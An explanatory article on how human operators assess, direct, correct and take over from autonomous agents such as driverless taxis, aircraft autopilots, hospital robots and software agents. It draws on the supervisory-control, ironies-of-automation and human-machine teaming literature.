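# How human operators direct, correct and take over from autonomous agents during unexpected events

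## Why autonomous agents still need human operators

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. Examples include driverless taxis, aircraft autopilots, many robots, and AI programs that write code or handle email for someone. Most agents work with an operator, a person responsible for helping or overseeing the agent, either on the spot or from a distance. Operators matter most in unexpected events, which are situations that the agent's designers did not prepare it to handle reliably or that its plan did not cover.

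Suppose a driverless taxi turns into a street where a water main has just burst. Brown water covers the lane, and a man in an orange jacket, possibly a city worker, is waving the car towards the pavement. The car stops and sends its camera images to an operator in a control room. She can tell the car that the man is directing traffic and the water is shallow, and leave it to decide what to do. This is assessment, the lowest level of help. She can also give direction, such as telling the car to leave the street and let its passenger out at the corner. If the car begins to creep into the water, she can stop that movement and leave the rest of the trip to the car, which is correction. Or she can arrange a handover, in which a person takes control of the driving, either remotely or by getting into the car. She has to choose using a few camera views of a street she was not thinking about a minute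 earlier.

### Supervisory control

The operator's job is called supervisory control. A person sets tasks for a machine, watches over it and steps in now and then, while a computer does the moment-to-moment controlling. The term is based on an analogy with a boss and staff, as Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explained in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a report for the US National Research Council. The boss gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize the results for the boss. In the strict sense, the computer also "closes the loop": it senses the effects of its own actions and adjusts them without waiting for the person.

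Supervisory control appealed early on partly because it helped people operate distant machines. Experiments in the 1960s showed that people control a remote arm or vehicle poorly when the signal takes time to arrive, and the lunar lander Surveyor showed the same problem on a real mission. The operator has to make a small move, wait to see the result, and move again. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* recounts how supervisory control offered a way around this, because the distant machine could take a goal from Earth and make the fast corrections itself.

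Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's work into five repeating steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result so as to plan better. The supervisor makes small adjustments continually while monitoring, but applies the lessons to planning only at long intervals. Their simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a late passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, which needs only a relay to reverse the automatic closing.

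Autonomous agents still need human operators mainly because designers cannot specify in advance everything that will happen. Sheridan gave this reason for keeping people involved in space work, where many tasks are too unpredictable to preprogram. Sheridan also noted that other tasks come up only once, so a special machine for them would be too heavy and expensive. This second reason applies even to events that designers foresee. Sheridan and Hennessy added a mathematical difficulty. Outside routine operation, engineers could not express the system's behaviour in equations or even define good control numerically, so experts of the time thought people were far better than computers at handling non-routine events.

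That last reason has weakened, since agents that learn from data do not need an engineer to supply the equations. But learning has not shortened the list of possible events. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build software agents to be flexible across many uses and contexts, and that this flexibility prevents anyone from listing every sequence of actions and every failure. Testing long chains of actions is also so expensive that most organisations deploying agents cannot afford reliable coverage. Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it is running.

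### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Even when a person is necessary, they may not be able to do the job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised the classic doubts about this, mainly using process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. It defines an irony as a set of circumstances with a result directly opposite to what one might expect. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) more bluntly defines it as a solution that increases the problem, and extends the criticism from automation to training and procedures.

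She argues that designers see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because people are good at them, and often nobody has thought about what support the operator needs to do them. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over, or calls someone more experienced, when it fails.

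The skill needed to take over fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of monitoring, the expert may have become a beginner again. He then has trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own recent correction. He also needs more skill than usual, because manual takeover usually happens when something is already wrong. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people acquire it by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

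Operators need awareness of the process as well as skill. While working, they keep in mind predictions and partly made decisions about the process, which take time to develop. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must suddenly act after hours of automatic running has not had this preparation and has to act on minimal information.

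Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Operators also face what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" if the designers installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than people. An operator cannot check those decisions as they happen. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the designers considered inadequate.

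She also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem can no longer be controlled. Two years later, a Boeing 747 on autopilot at 41,000 feet near San Francisco lost power in its outermost right engine. The autopilot kept the aircraft straight by lowering the left wing while the pilots dealt with their falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled right and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet.

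Her "final irony" is that the most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators get no practice from ordinary work. She suggested short periods of hands-on control in each shift, or simulators. Simulators cannot cover faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies. Where a failure runs its course within seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response rather than a human one. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

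### Out of the loop

Bainbridge drew on scattered studies and on reasoning, and later researchers tested parts of her argument. They call an operator "out of the loop" when he has lost track of a process because a machine has been running it, and they call the poor takeover that follows "out-of-the-loop performance". In 1995 the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley and her co-author Kiris studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions. When the system failed, the people with a weaker grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. The researchers thought this weaker grasp most likely came from the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. How much of their grasp people lost depended greatly on how much control they kept while working with the system. This finding is more hopeful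 than Bainbridge's argument might suggest, because designers can choose how much the operator goes on doing.

The delay has two parts. People are slow to detect that something is wrong, and then slow to understand again what the system is doing. Endsley (2018) lists these separately in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*. Because the flooded taxi stops and calls for help, its operator doesn't have to detect the problem, but still needs time to understand what the taxi is doing.

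Sometimes an operator misunderstands what a machine is set to do, even though it is working properly. An automation surprise occurs when an automatic system does something its operator did not expect, or does not do something the operator expected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, collected questions that pilots ask at such moments, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" They found surprises most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews generally noticed the mismatch from the aircraft's odd behaviour, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. By then, they might have little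 time left to recover.

During a test flight at Toulouse in 1994, the crew of an Airbus A330 switched on the autopilot six seconds after take-off, with a target altitude of 2,000 feet. The autopilot calculated a smooth level-off while both engines were running and the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute. Two seconds later the crew cut the left engine to idle to simulate an engine failure, and the autopilot changed mode without the pilots realising it. The aircraft could climb at only 2,000 feet a minute on one engine, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the old rate of climb, in a mode that did not limit how far the nose could rise. The pilots knew that something was wrong but could not tell what the autopilot was doing. By the time the captain disconnected it, the nose was more than 31 degrees up, and he could not save the aircraft.

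Such accidents are rare. Woods and Sarter stress that most breakdowns between crew and automation have no significant consequences, because experienced people work around the automation's awkward behavior. In a review cited in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023), Gawron counted 26 accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand the automation and work with it correctly.

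### The automation conundrum

*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) summarized this research as the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. In road tests of driverless cars, Google's cars (later Waymo's) drove 1,244 miles per disengagement, or switch out of self-driving, in 2015 and 5,596 miles in 2017, according to figures Endsley took from reports filed in California. The person behind the wheel therefore had to stay attentive over more than four times the distance between takeovers.

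The conundrum describes a tendency, and better automation can still make a system safer overall. Suppose an agent meets 100 events a year that it cannot handle, and its operator rescues 80 of them, so 20 go wrong. If a better agent leaves only 10 such events, and the operator's success rate halves to 40 per cent, six go wrong. But those six could do more harm than the original 20 if the remaining events are the worst of the 100. Endsley describes a similar possibility, which the psychologist Chris Wickens called the lumberjack effect: automation can improve routine performance but also lead to more catastrophic results when the situation is not routine. The size of the problem therefore depends on how often the agent gets stuck, how bad those cases are, and how far the operator's readiness has slipped, and the conundrum covers only the last of these.

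People are also poor judges of their own readiness. In a study of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their situational awareness, while 45 per cent reported becoming more complacent. Endsley expects agents built by machine learning to worsen the problem, because even their developers often cannot say which features of a situation the agent is responding to, and its behaviour may change as it learns.

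Supervisors of software agents already show some of the same signs. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks its user for permission so often that the user stops paying close attention to what he is approving. His attention fails even though he is busy, unlike Bainbridge's plant operator, who stares at a steady dial. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its stated plan.

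### Four kinds of agent

The difficulty is common to vehicles, aircraft, robots and software agents, but the time available to respond varies widely. A pilot who receives an automatic instruction to avoid another aircraft has roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the two are closest, while a driver who hears a collision warning has a few seconds at most. A robot at a distant site may not need a quick response, but its operator sees it after a delay and through a narrow view. Software agents can often wait for an answer without harm, but while running they act faster than anyone can meaningfully review, and some of their actions, such as deleting files or moving money, are hard to undo.

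Three properties of an agent affect whether its operator can help in time: observability, predictability and directability. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) treats them as requirements for robots that work with people, and they recur in the argument that automation should be a "team player". Observability is how well people can see what the agent is doing, why, and how it is coping. The taxi's operator, for example, needs to know whether the car stopped for the water or for the man. Predictability is how well people can foresee what the agent will do next, including what the car will do if the operator does not reply. Directability is how easily people can change what the agent does while it works. Even an operator who fully understands the flooded street can do little for the passenger if her only control is a "continue" button.

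## The argument for designing automation as a team player

If the flooded taxi's operator presses "continue" and the car stalls in deep water, the company's report may well blame her. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) objected to this practice in *How to make automated systems team players*. They wrote that when people and machines perform badly together, the traditional assumption is "human error". In their view, many such systems work at all only because resourceful operators get around machines that communicate little and cooperate badly.

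Accident statistics leave out the accidents that operators prevent. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) contrasts an often-quoted statistic, that human error plays a part in over 80 per cent of airline accidents, with a 2013 study in which airline pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. If even one in 10,000 of those situations had ended in an accident, there would be accidents every day. The one-in-five figure is self-reported and doesn't show how often the automation caused the problem, so it is better evidence that operators are resourceful than that machines are poor team players. A field study of scientists working with a remote rover gives more direct evidence about the machines. Johnson and colleagues report that as the rover became more autonomous, its lack of transparency became the biggest problem, and the scientists had trouble working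 out why it made certain decisions.

Christoffersen and Woods wanted designers to build in observability and directability from the beginning. Adding a better screen later may not be enough. Johnson and colleagues point out that an operator can help a robot choose its route only if the robot's navigation program is written to accept outside guidance.

Christoffersen and Woods also described a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. In practice, someone has to instruct the machine, check it and fit other work around it. Johnson and Vera give the example of the US Department of Defense, where investments in autonomy raised operating costs instead of lowering them.

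### The basic compact and common ground

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) describe what a good team player does, starting from Herbert Clark's work on how two people manage a conversation. They call an activity joint if the participants intend to work together and what each one does depends on what the others do. Two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms don't meet this definition, because neither is responding to the other.

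People in a joint activity make a "basic compact", a usually unspoken agreement to do the work that coordination requires. Suppose Bob wants to follow Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way. Alice needs to know that he is following, so that she can slow down and avoid complicated short cuts. Bob needs to know that she has agreed to lead him. Otherwise he may see her turn down several side streets, decide that she is lost and drive off, while she circles back to look for him. Under the compact, anyone who means to drop out must tell the others. The participants don't need to share a goal. Drivers on a motorway coordinate all the time, though each only wants to complete their own journey safely.

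The compact also commits people to maintaining common ground, the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that bear on the work. Klein and colleagues describe a senior anaesthetist who returned to the operating theatre partway through brain surgery, looked at the monitors and said "Nice and tachycardic", meaning the patient's heart was beating fast. The junior anaesthetist answered that this was "better than nice and bradycardic". That reply was enough for the senior anaesthetist to realise that the heart had first slowed down and that the fast rate was an overshoot from the treatment.

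Common ground of this kind comes from what people knew beforehand, what has happened since they started, and the current state of the work. The senior anaesthetist had missed only the recent events, and a few words were enough to explain them. When the call comes in, the taxi's operator likewise knows about roads and can see the street, but she doesn't know what the car has already tried. Klein and colleagues stress that common ground is a process of testing and repairing what people think they share, so a single status message at the start of the call won't be enough.

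### Ten challenges

Also in 2004, Klein's group set out ten challenges for anyone trying to make automation a team player. Five of them describe abilities that an agent needs throughout the work:

- It has to keep to a basic compact, which includes signalling that it can no longer do its part.
- It needs an adequate model of the other participants, so that it can detect when one of them is in difficulty or has changed the plan.
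- It and its human partners must be able to predict each other.
- It has to interpret people's signals, such as a pause or a quickening pace.
- Its planning software has to treat every plan as provisional, so that people can help revise it.

Predictability can conflict with other design goals. An agent that adapts to its operator's way of working becomes harder to predict, and the operator may then be reluctant to adapt to it.

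The other five matter most when something goes wrong. One is to make the agent's status and intentions obvious, including its targets, limits and next actions. People often work out what a colleague is thinking by imagining themselves in that person's place, but this rarely works with a machine. Klein's group therefore disagreed with the common advice to build automation that people barely notice.

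Agents must also be directable. The group favoured policies, which are limits on an agent's behaviour. People can change these limits while the agent is running, without rewriting its code. A taxi company could use a policy to bar all its cars from the flooded street. A policy also makes the agent easier to predict, at least in the actions the policy covers.

Goal negotiation becomes necessary when events disrupt the plan. The taxi may still be heading for the passenger's address when the operator mainly wants the street clear for a fire engine. To resolve this conflict, the operator has to see which goals the taxi is pursuing and which others it could adopt. If the software cannot represent or change its goals, she can only block its actions one at a time.

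Managing attention is perhaps the hardest of the ten challenges. An autopilot can silently compensate for ice on one wing, as the Boeing 747's autopilot did for its failed engine, and the crew may learn of the problem only when the autopilot nears its limit. A human co-pilot would probably mention having to hold the wheel further and further over. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but because the threshold doesn't change with the situation, the alarm tends to come too early or too late.

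Even a prominent signal may go unnoticed. At an army exercise the group observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander phoned one of his staff to make sure he had seen it. The display could not show the commander what each person had noticed.

The last challenge is to limit the effort that coordination takes. Every update, question and acknowledgement takes someone's time, so an agent that reports everything is also a bad partner. People supervising software agents, for example, develop approval fatigue when the agents ask for their attention too often.

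Klein's group did not think any current or foreseeable automation could fully enter into a basic compact. They imagined that future agents might take part as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing nuance. Agents now handle language far better, but they can converse fluently without having common ground with people. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on AI that helps people make decisions, including in healthcare, and found a "fluency trap" that often raises people's trust without improving their decisions.

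### Starting from interdependence

Johnson and colleagues complained that engineers cannot build a robot from most models of teamwork, which list desirable qualities such as clear roles and effective communication. In their own method, coactive design, the designer first identifies how the person and the machine depend on each other in a particular task, then works out what each must be able to see, predict and change.

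Some of these dependencies are hard, meaning that the work cannot go ahead without help. A robot that cannot open doors needs someone to open them. Others are soft, meaning that the help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable. Remarks such as "I'm running late" or "It has started to rain" are help of this kind. In a small pilot study, Johnson and colleagues had 12 people, in teams of various sizes, collect coloured blocks from a set of rooms in a fixed order. Each player could see only the room they were in. About 60 per cent of what they said to each other was progress reports and news about where blocks were, although they could have finished the task without it. The teams included no machines, so the study shows only how much optional help people give each other.

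To apply the method, a designer breaks the task into steps and lists what each step requires. The designer then rates how well each participant could do the step alone and how much each could help another do it. The table below simplifies part of Johnson and colleagues' analysis for a contest in which a simulated humanoid robot had to pick up a hose. The operator was remote, and the organisers delayed all signals by at least half a second.

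| Step | Robot | Operator | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its balance while walking | Must do this alone | Cannot help, because of the delay | A reliable walking program |
| Recognise the hose | Cannot do it | Can do it easily | Live video, and a way to mark the hose's position for the robot |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | A preview of the arm's position, and a way to adjust it |
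| Check the grip | Cannot do it | Can do it with a suitable view | A view from any angle, and a chance to check before the robot lifts |

When positioning the robot's hand, for example, the operator had to see where it was in relation to the hose. The robot's own camera could not always show this because the hand got in the way, so the team built a three-dimensional model that he could view from any side. He also had to predict whether the arm could reach the position he wanted, so a virtual arm turned from green to red when that position was out of reach. To change the position, he dragged the virtual hand instead of setting each joint separately.

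The table also explains a mistake the team made. They recorded a successful grasp and lift as a script, a fixed sequence of movements, and had the robot replay it. The robot could not check its own grip, the replay gave the operator no chance to check it either, and the replay failed repeatedly. The team then played the script one step at a time and previewed each movement, but a failed step still meant abandoning the script. Finally, they let the operator alter, repeat or skip any step, and they won the contest with this version.

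Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented these features without their method. They claim only that the method is repeatable and gives designers a standard for judging a feature. By that standard, a feature should provide just enough information, since too much can be as harmful as too little.

The method is weaker for unexpected events because the analysis starts from the situation the designer anticipates, so the table cannot cover a step that nobody thought of. The best a designer can do is keep several ways of doing each step available, including clumsy ones. The hose team kept the old joint-by-joint control of the arm. The operator used it for only about one arm command in a hundred, but three of the team's five runs would have failed without it.

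### Whether a machine can be a teammate

The dispute over the word "teammate" predates all of this work. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces it to the computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider, who hoped for a partnership between people and computers, and Douglas Engelbart, whose vision leads to treating computers as tools.

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued against robot teammates in 2007. They said that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so robots may prove untrustworthy and people will reject them from teams. Nass's earlier research had shown that people readily respond to computers in social ways, which many designers took as a reason to make machines more humanlike. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2021 book, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman calls this inference a fallacy and quotes Groom and Nass's later verdict with approval: "Simply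 put, robots fail as teammates." They thought that calling robots teammates did harm because it leads people to expect a human partner and then be disappointed.

Shneiderman objects to the teammate metaphor partly because computers are not legally or morally accountable, and he thinks they never will be. He regards the Mars rovers and surgical robots as "tele-bots", devices under human control, however much automation they contain. He also thinks the metaphor produces worse designs because it encourages engineers to copy human abilities. One team had its rescue robot send text messages describing the camera's view, when a photograph would have given the operators more detail, faster.

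Defenders of the team metaphor often reply that search-and-rescue teams include dogs. A contributor to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group mentioned this argument in 2023. A dog is a useful member of the team even though no court would hold it liable for missing a survivor. The example answers the objection about accountability well, but it is weaker on goals, because a dog wants things that its handler can use to win its cooperation.

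Klein and colleagues partly answer the question about goals, since their theory does not require participants to share one. But it does require them to intend to work together and to give up some of what they want in the short term. If an agent has no intentions, its designers have to make that commitment on its behalf. The convoy example shows that this is risky, because Bob and Alice get into difficulty when a third person makes the arrangement and neither can be sure what the other agreed to. An operator is in Bob's position if the manufacturer promised that the car would always alert her before giving up control, but nobody told her which failures the promise covers.

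Johnson and Vera define teaming as managing interdependence, which avoids the question of machine minds. It requires understanding who relies on whom, being able to share information and ask for help, and judging when to do so. Shneiderman's complaint about copying people does not apply to this definition. The hose team's movable view and colour-changing arm have no human counterpart, and Shneiderman could reasonably call them features of a good tele-bot. He even cites the ten challenges as realistic, including the need for machines to be predictable and controllable.

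Other researchers disagree and take the comparison with human teams further. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, argue that the social elements of human teams are also central to teams of people and machines. A designer who accepts this will spend effort on the relationship between operator and agent, whereas Shneiderman would put that effort into displays and controls.

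Calling an AI a "teammate" may itself affect how people respond to it. *What's in a Name?* (2026) surveyed 751 employees who used AI at work and ran two experiments with written scenarios. Employees who already saw their AI as a teammate were more willing to accept it. In the experiments, calling an AI a teammate led people to see it as having more of a mind, which tended to increase acceptance. With that effect controlled for, the label lowered some measures of acceptance. These results don't show whether an operator would notice a failing agent sooner, and a more accepting operator might well notice later.

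### What remains without the word "team"

Most of the argument still holds if designers stop calling the machine a teammate. "The agent must honour the basic compact" can become "the agent must send a warning whenever it stops doing its assigned job" with no loss to the operator. Designers can also require the agent to show its status and next action, let people redirect it, and limit how often it interrupts, all without using the word. Goal negotiation still works in a reduced form, where the agent displays its goals and the operator edits them. Only the social ideas depend on the word "teammate": loyalty, mutual obligation, and the expectation that a partner will look after your interests when nobody has specified them. An operator who relies on these in an emergency may be relying on something the designers did not build.

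Recent restatements of the argument have mostly moved towards plain requirements. In *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, researchers at MITRE, a US research organisation, turned the literature into interface requirements that military buyers could use. Morey, Walli and colleagues at Ohio State University drew up ten requirements for machines in *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (2023). They wrote that forty years of design guidance had had no large-scale impact, partly because nobody had put it into language designers could use.

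Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, expanded the list to 14 heuristics, or rules of thumb. They revised the wording after eight practitioners tried the rules on five designs, and again after 13 others each used them to rate two technologies. These trials tested whether designers could understand and apply the rules. The researchers say that tests of whether operators do better with the resulting designs are still to come.

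Several of the heuristics make the older advice more specific. Jalaeian and colleagues rank the ways a machine can intervene, from displaying information, through highlighting, recommending and interrupting, to blocking the user's work or taking control. They advise designers to use the stronger forms sparingly, because a forceful but misleading prompt can make a person perform much worse. They also give people more authority over automation than the language of teamwork would suggest. Automation must defer to people, who must always be able to take full control. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

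They add that the operator's workload must leave her time to monitor the agent and step in. If other tasks overload her, she will be unable to use her right to take over, yet she will be held responsible for actions she could not have controlled.

Jalaeian and colleagues' most useful amendment concerns agents that go wrong without detecting it. The basic compact requires a partner to report when it is struggling, but they point out that automation cannot reliably tell when its picture of the world is wrong. A car with mud on its sensors may register obstacles all over a clear road, and it will send no warning because it has detected no fault. They want the display to show the agent's interpretation alongside other information about the world, so that a person can spot the mismatch. For the flooded taxi, the display could show the car's estimate of the water's depth next to the live camera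 picture, where the operator can see that the water has reached the door sills of a parked van.

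## Four levels of help and the controls each one needs

The four levels of help differ in who judges the situation, who chooses the action and who carries it out. In assessment, the operator only judges the situation, and the agent chooses and acts. In direction, she also makes part of the choice by setting a goal, a plan or a limit, and the agent works out the individual actions. In correction, she chooses one action and leaves the rest of the task to the agent. After a handover, she judges, chooses and acts until she gives the task back.

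Some cases fall near the line between direction and correction. "Take the other corridor" is direction, because the agent still chooses every turn and stop along the way, whereas "don't go through that gap" is correction. Refusing an agent permission to delete a file is also correction, because the operator decides one action without changing the task.

The levels are ordered by how closely the operator gets involved in the agent's individual actions, not by difficulty. For example, deciding whether a man in an orange jacket works for the city may be harder than pressing a stop button.

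The four steps come from several published scales, none of which has exactly this set. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues) lists five ways for a person and a robot to divide control. Supervisory control covers both correction and direction, because a person watches constantly and can stop the robot or rearrange its plan. Handover corresponds to traded control, in which the person takes over completely for a difficult part of the job and then returns control to the robot. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the role closest to assessment, in which a software agent leads the work and consults its user for knowledge and preferences.

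Two other four-step scales classify a machine or the way it is operating, whereas the levels of help classify what an operator does in a single episode. One machine may therefore need all four levels of help in an afternoon. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sorts AI applications by whether a person confirms every action, takes part in each task, steps in only when something goes wrong, or stays out altogether. The scale in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) starts at remote control, where the machine takes no initiative.

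### A robot and a blocked corridor

Suppose a hospital robot is taking antibiotics from the pharmacy to a ward when it finds an empty bed blocking the corridor. It stops and calls a remote operator, who looks after a dozen such robots.

The robot cannot tell whether the bed is about to move. The operator sees through its camera that a porter is holding one end of the bed and watching the lift doors. She answers that the corridor will probably clear soon. The robot compares a short wait with a four-minute detour, and waits. The operator's help is assessment because she left the choice to the robot, whereas telling it to wait would have meant making the choice herself.

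The lift turns out to be broken, and the porter goes off to find an engineer. The operator knows that the ward gives antibiotics at three o'clock, and that the linen the robot is also carrying can arrive at any time. She gives the robot direction by telling it to deliver the antibiotics first, use the east corridor and keep out of the isolation bay. The robot plans a route within those limits and drives it.

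In the east corridor, a patient is sitting in a chair next to a drip stand. The robot detects the chair and the stand but misses the thin tube between them, and it starts to drive through the gap. The operator is still watching, so she presses stop and marks the gap as closed. The robot backs up, goes round the chair and continues to the ward. She has corrected one movement without changing the destination or the rest of the route.

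Outside the ward, the robot catches a wheel on a fire door, and each attempt to free itself makes things worse. The operator takes control with a joystick, but the camera view is too poor for her to free the robot, so she asks a nurse to pull it out by hand. While there, the nurse also takes the antibiotics from the drawer. Before the robot takes control back, it has to check where it is, whether its drawer is shut and whether it still has a delivery to make.

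The operator used a different control each time. If the hospital had given her only a joystick, she would have had to drive the robot herself, round the bed and past the patient, leaving the other eleven robots unwatched.

| Level | What the agent must show | What the operator must be able to do | Time and context needed | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | What it has detected, what it is unsure of, and a view of the scene | Answer a question, name an object or correct a wrong reading | Often under a minute, and mostly knowledge of the immediate scene | The agent confirms the answer and chooses its next action |
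| Direction | Its goals, plan and limits, and how a change would affect them | Change the destination, route, priorities or limits | Often minutes, and knowledge of the wider task and who else it affects | The agent finishes the task, or the operator's change expires |
| Correction | What it is doing now and will do next, early enough to prevent it | Stop, change or undo that action | Sometimes only seconds; stopping needs less context than undoing | The agent confirms the change and resumes the task |
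| Handover | Who has control, the state of the machine, and a live view | Operate the machine directly, and give control back | Time to understand the situation, and practised skill | The operator gives control back and the agent checks what has changed |

The times are rough and depend on the machine. For a software agent about to delete files, correction might require a list of the files, a pause before the deletion and a way to restore them. If the agent can wait, a slow reader could have an hour to make the correction.

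*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) lists similar requirements. The operator should be able to reach the controls quickly, see who is in charge at every moment, and undo an intervention that turns out badly. Herrmann derived these requirements from general principles of interface design and notes that no empirical study had done so.

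Designers can easily neglect the last column. Automatic braking in trucks sometimes reacts needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers switch it off near slip roads and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the braking for a preset time and signals when it is active again. Handover has the opposite problem, because the machine may resume too readily. Kortenkamp and colleagues give the example of a person who forgets to secure a fastener before the robot resumes work that depends on it being secured.

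### How other scales divide the work

Herrmann's taxonomy has six levels of intervention, each a temporary change after which the automatic system carries on as before:

1. The person interrupts the system and lets it resume. A driver might halt automatic parking while a group of young children walks past.
2. The person takes over in detail, for example by driving through roadworks. Short commands such as "slow down" also belong here.
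3. The person temporarily changes the data, thresholds or rules that the system uses.
4. The person makes such a change as an experiment. A plant operator who doubts a warning about a pump might raise the alarm threshold, then check whether earlier, correct warnings would still have appeared.
5. The person makes a change whose effects come later, such as reducing a garden's watering for several days.
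6. The person changes several connected processes and has to consider how they affect each other.

In one of Herrmann's examples, a self-parking car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, and the driver can influence this single movement in several ways. She can take over and park the car herself, tell it to turn sooner this time, or press a button for each change of direction. She can also stand in front of the tree, so that the car detects an obstacle and turns. This resembles assessment because she changes what the car perceives and leaves the response to the car, though few operators would want to use this method.

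The best-known scale is much older and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It sets out ten levels of automation, from full human control to full machine control. At the lowest level, the person makes the decisions. Over the next few levels, the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level 5, it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes its choice in time. At level 7, it acts and then reports what it did, at level 8, it reports only if asked, and at level 9, it decides whether to report. At level 10, it decides everything.

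Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer tells the person afterwards, so they are much the same for someone trying to help during an unexpected event. The scale also assumes the goal is fixed. It describes how a person and a computer choose an action, but not how an operator changes the machine's goal.

Feng and colleagues base their scale on the user's role and illustrate it with an agent that researches and writes a report. At level 1 the user is an "operator", who plans and runs the work while the agent helps on request. At level 2 the user is a "collaborator", who shares the plan with the agent and can take over its part at any time. At level 3 the user is a "consultant", who can pause the agent, comment on its work and have it repeat steps, but may be unable to take control or edit the results directly. At level 4 the user is an "approver", whom the agent consults only when something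 blocks it, such as a missing password or an action that needs permission. At level 5 the user is an "observer", who can read the agent's activity log and switch the agent off.

| Level of help | Herrmann | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | No separate level | Not covered | Mainly consultant |
| Direction | Level 3, or higher if the effects are delayed or spread | Not covered | Collaborator and consultant |
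| Correction | Level 1 for stopping, level 2 for a short command | Levels 5 and 6, by refusing or vetoing | Mainly collaborator and approver |
| Handover | Level 2 | A return to the lowest level | Collaborator; may be missing from level 3 upwards |

Unlike the older tradition, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the designer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a simple one run unsupervised if its task is narrow enough. The hospital could therefore keep its robot at a low level of autonomy even after the robot's driving improves.

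### Which kind of help is hardest

Herrmann orders interventions by mental effort and places taking the wheel below changing a rule. The first three levels of the taxonomy correspond roughly to correction, handover and direction, so handover is in the middle rather than at the end. The reasoning comes from action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people form goals, make plans and adjust them based on the results. Taking the wheel requires less effort because the driver can rely on habit and sees the effect of each movement at once, while someone changing a rule has to anticipate what the system will do with it.

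The delivery robot shows why this is plausible. Suppose it normally stays at least 60 centimetres from beds. To get it past one bed, the operator could drive it for ten seconds while watching the gap, or she could reduce the minimum distance to 30 centimetres for the next hour. Changing the minimum takes one click, but she would have to think about every bed the robot might pass in that hour, including one with a patient's arm hanging over the side.

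But planning is only one source of difficulty. Herrmann's driver is standing beside the car and has driven all her life. The operator in the basement sees the corridor through one camera, has not driven a robot since her training, and took over because something had already gone wrong. Her skills may have faded in the way Bainbridge described, and a delayed signal would make steering even harder. For her, changing the limit could well be easier than steering.

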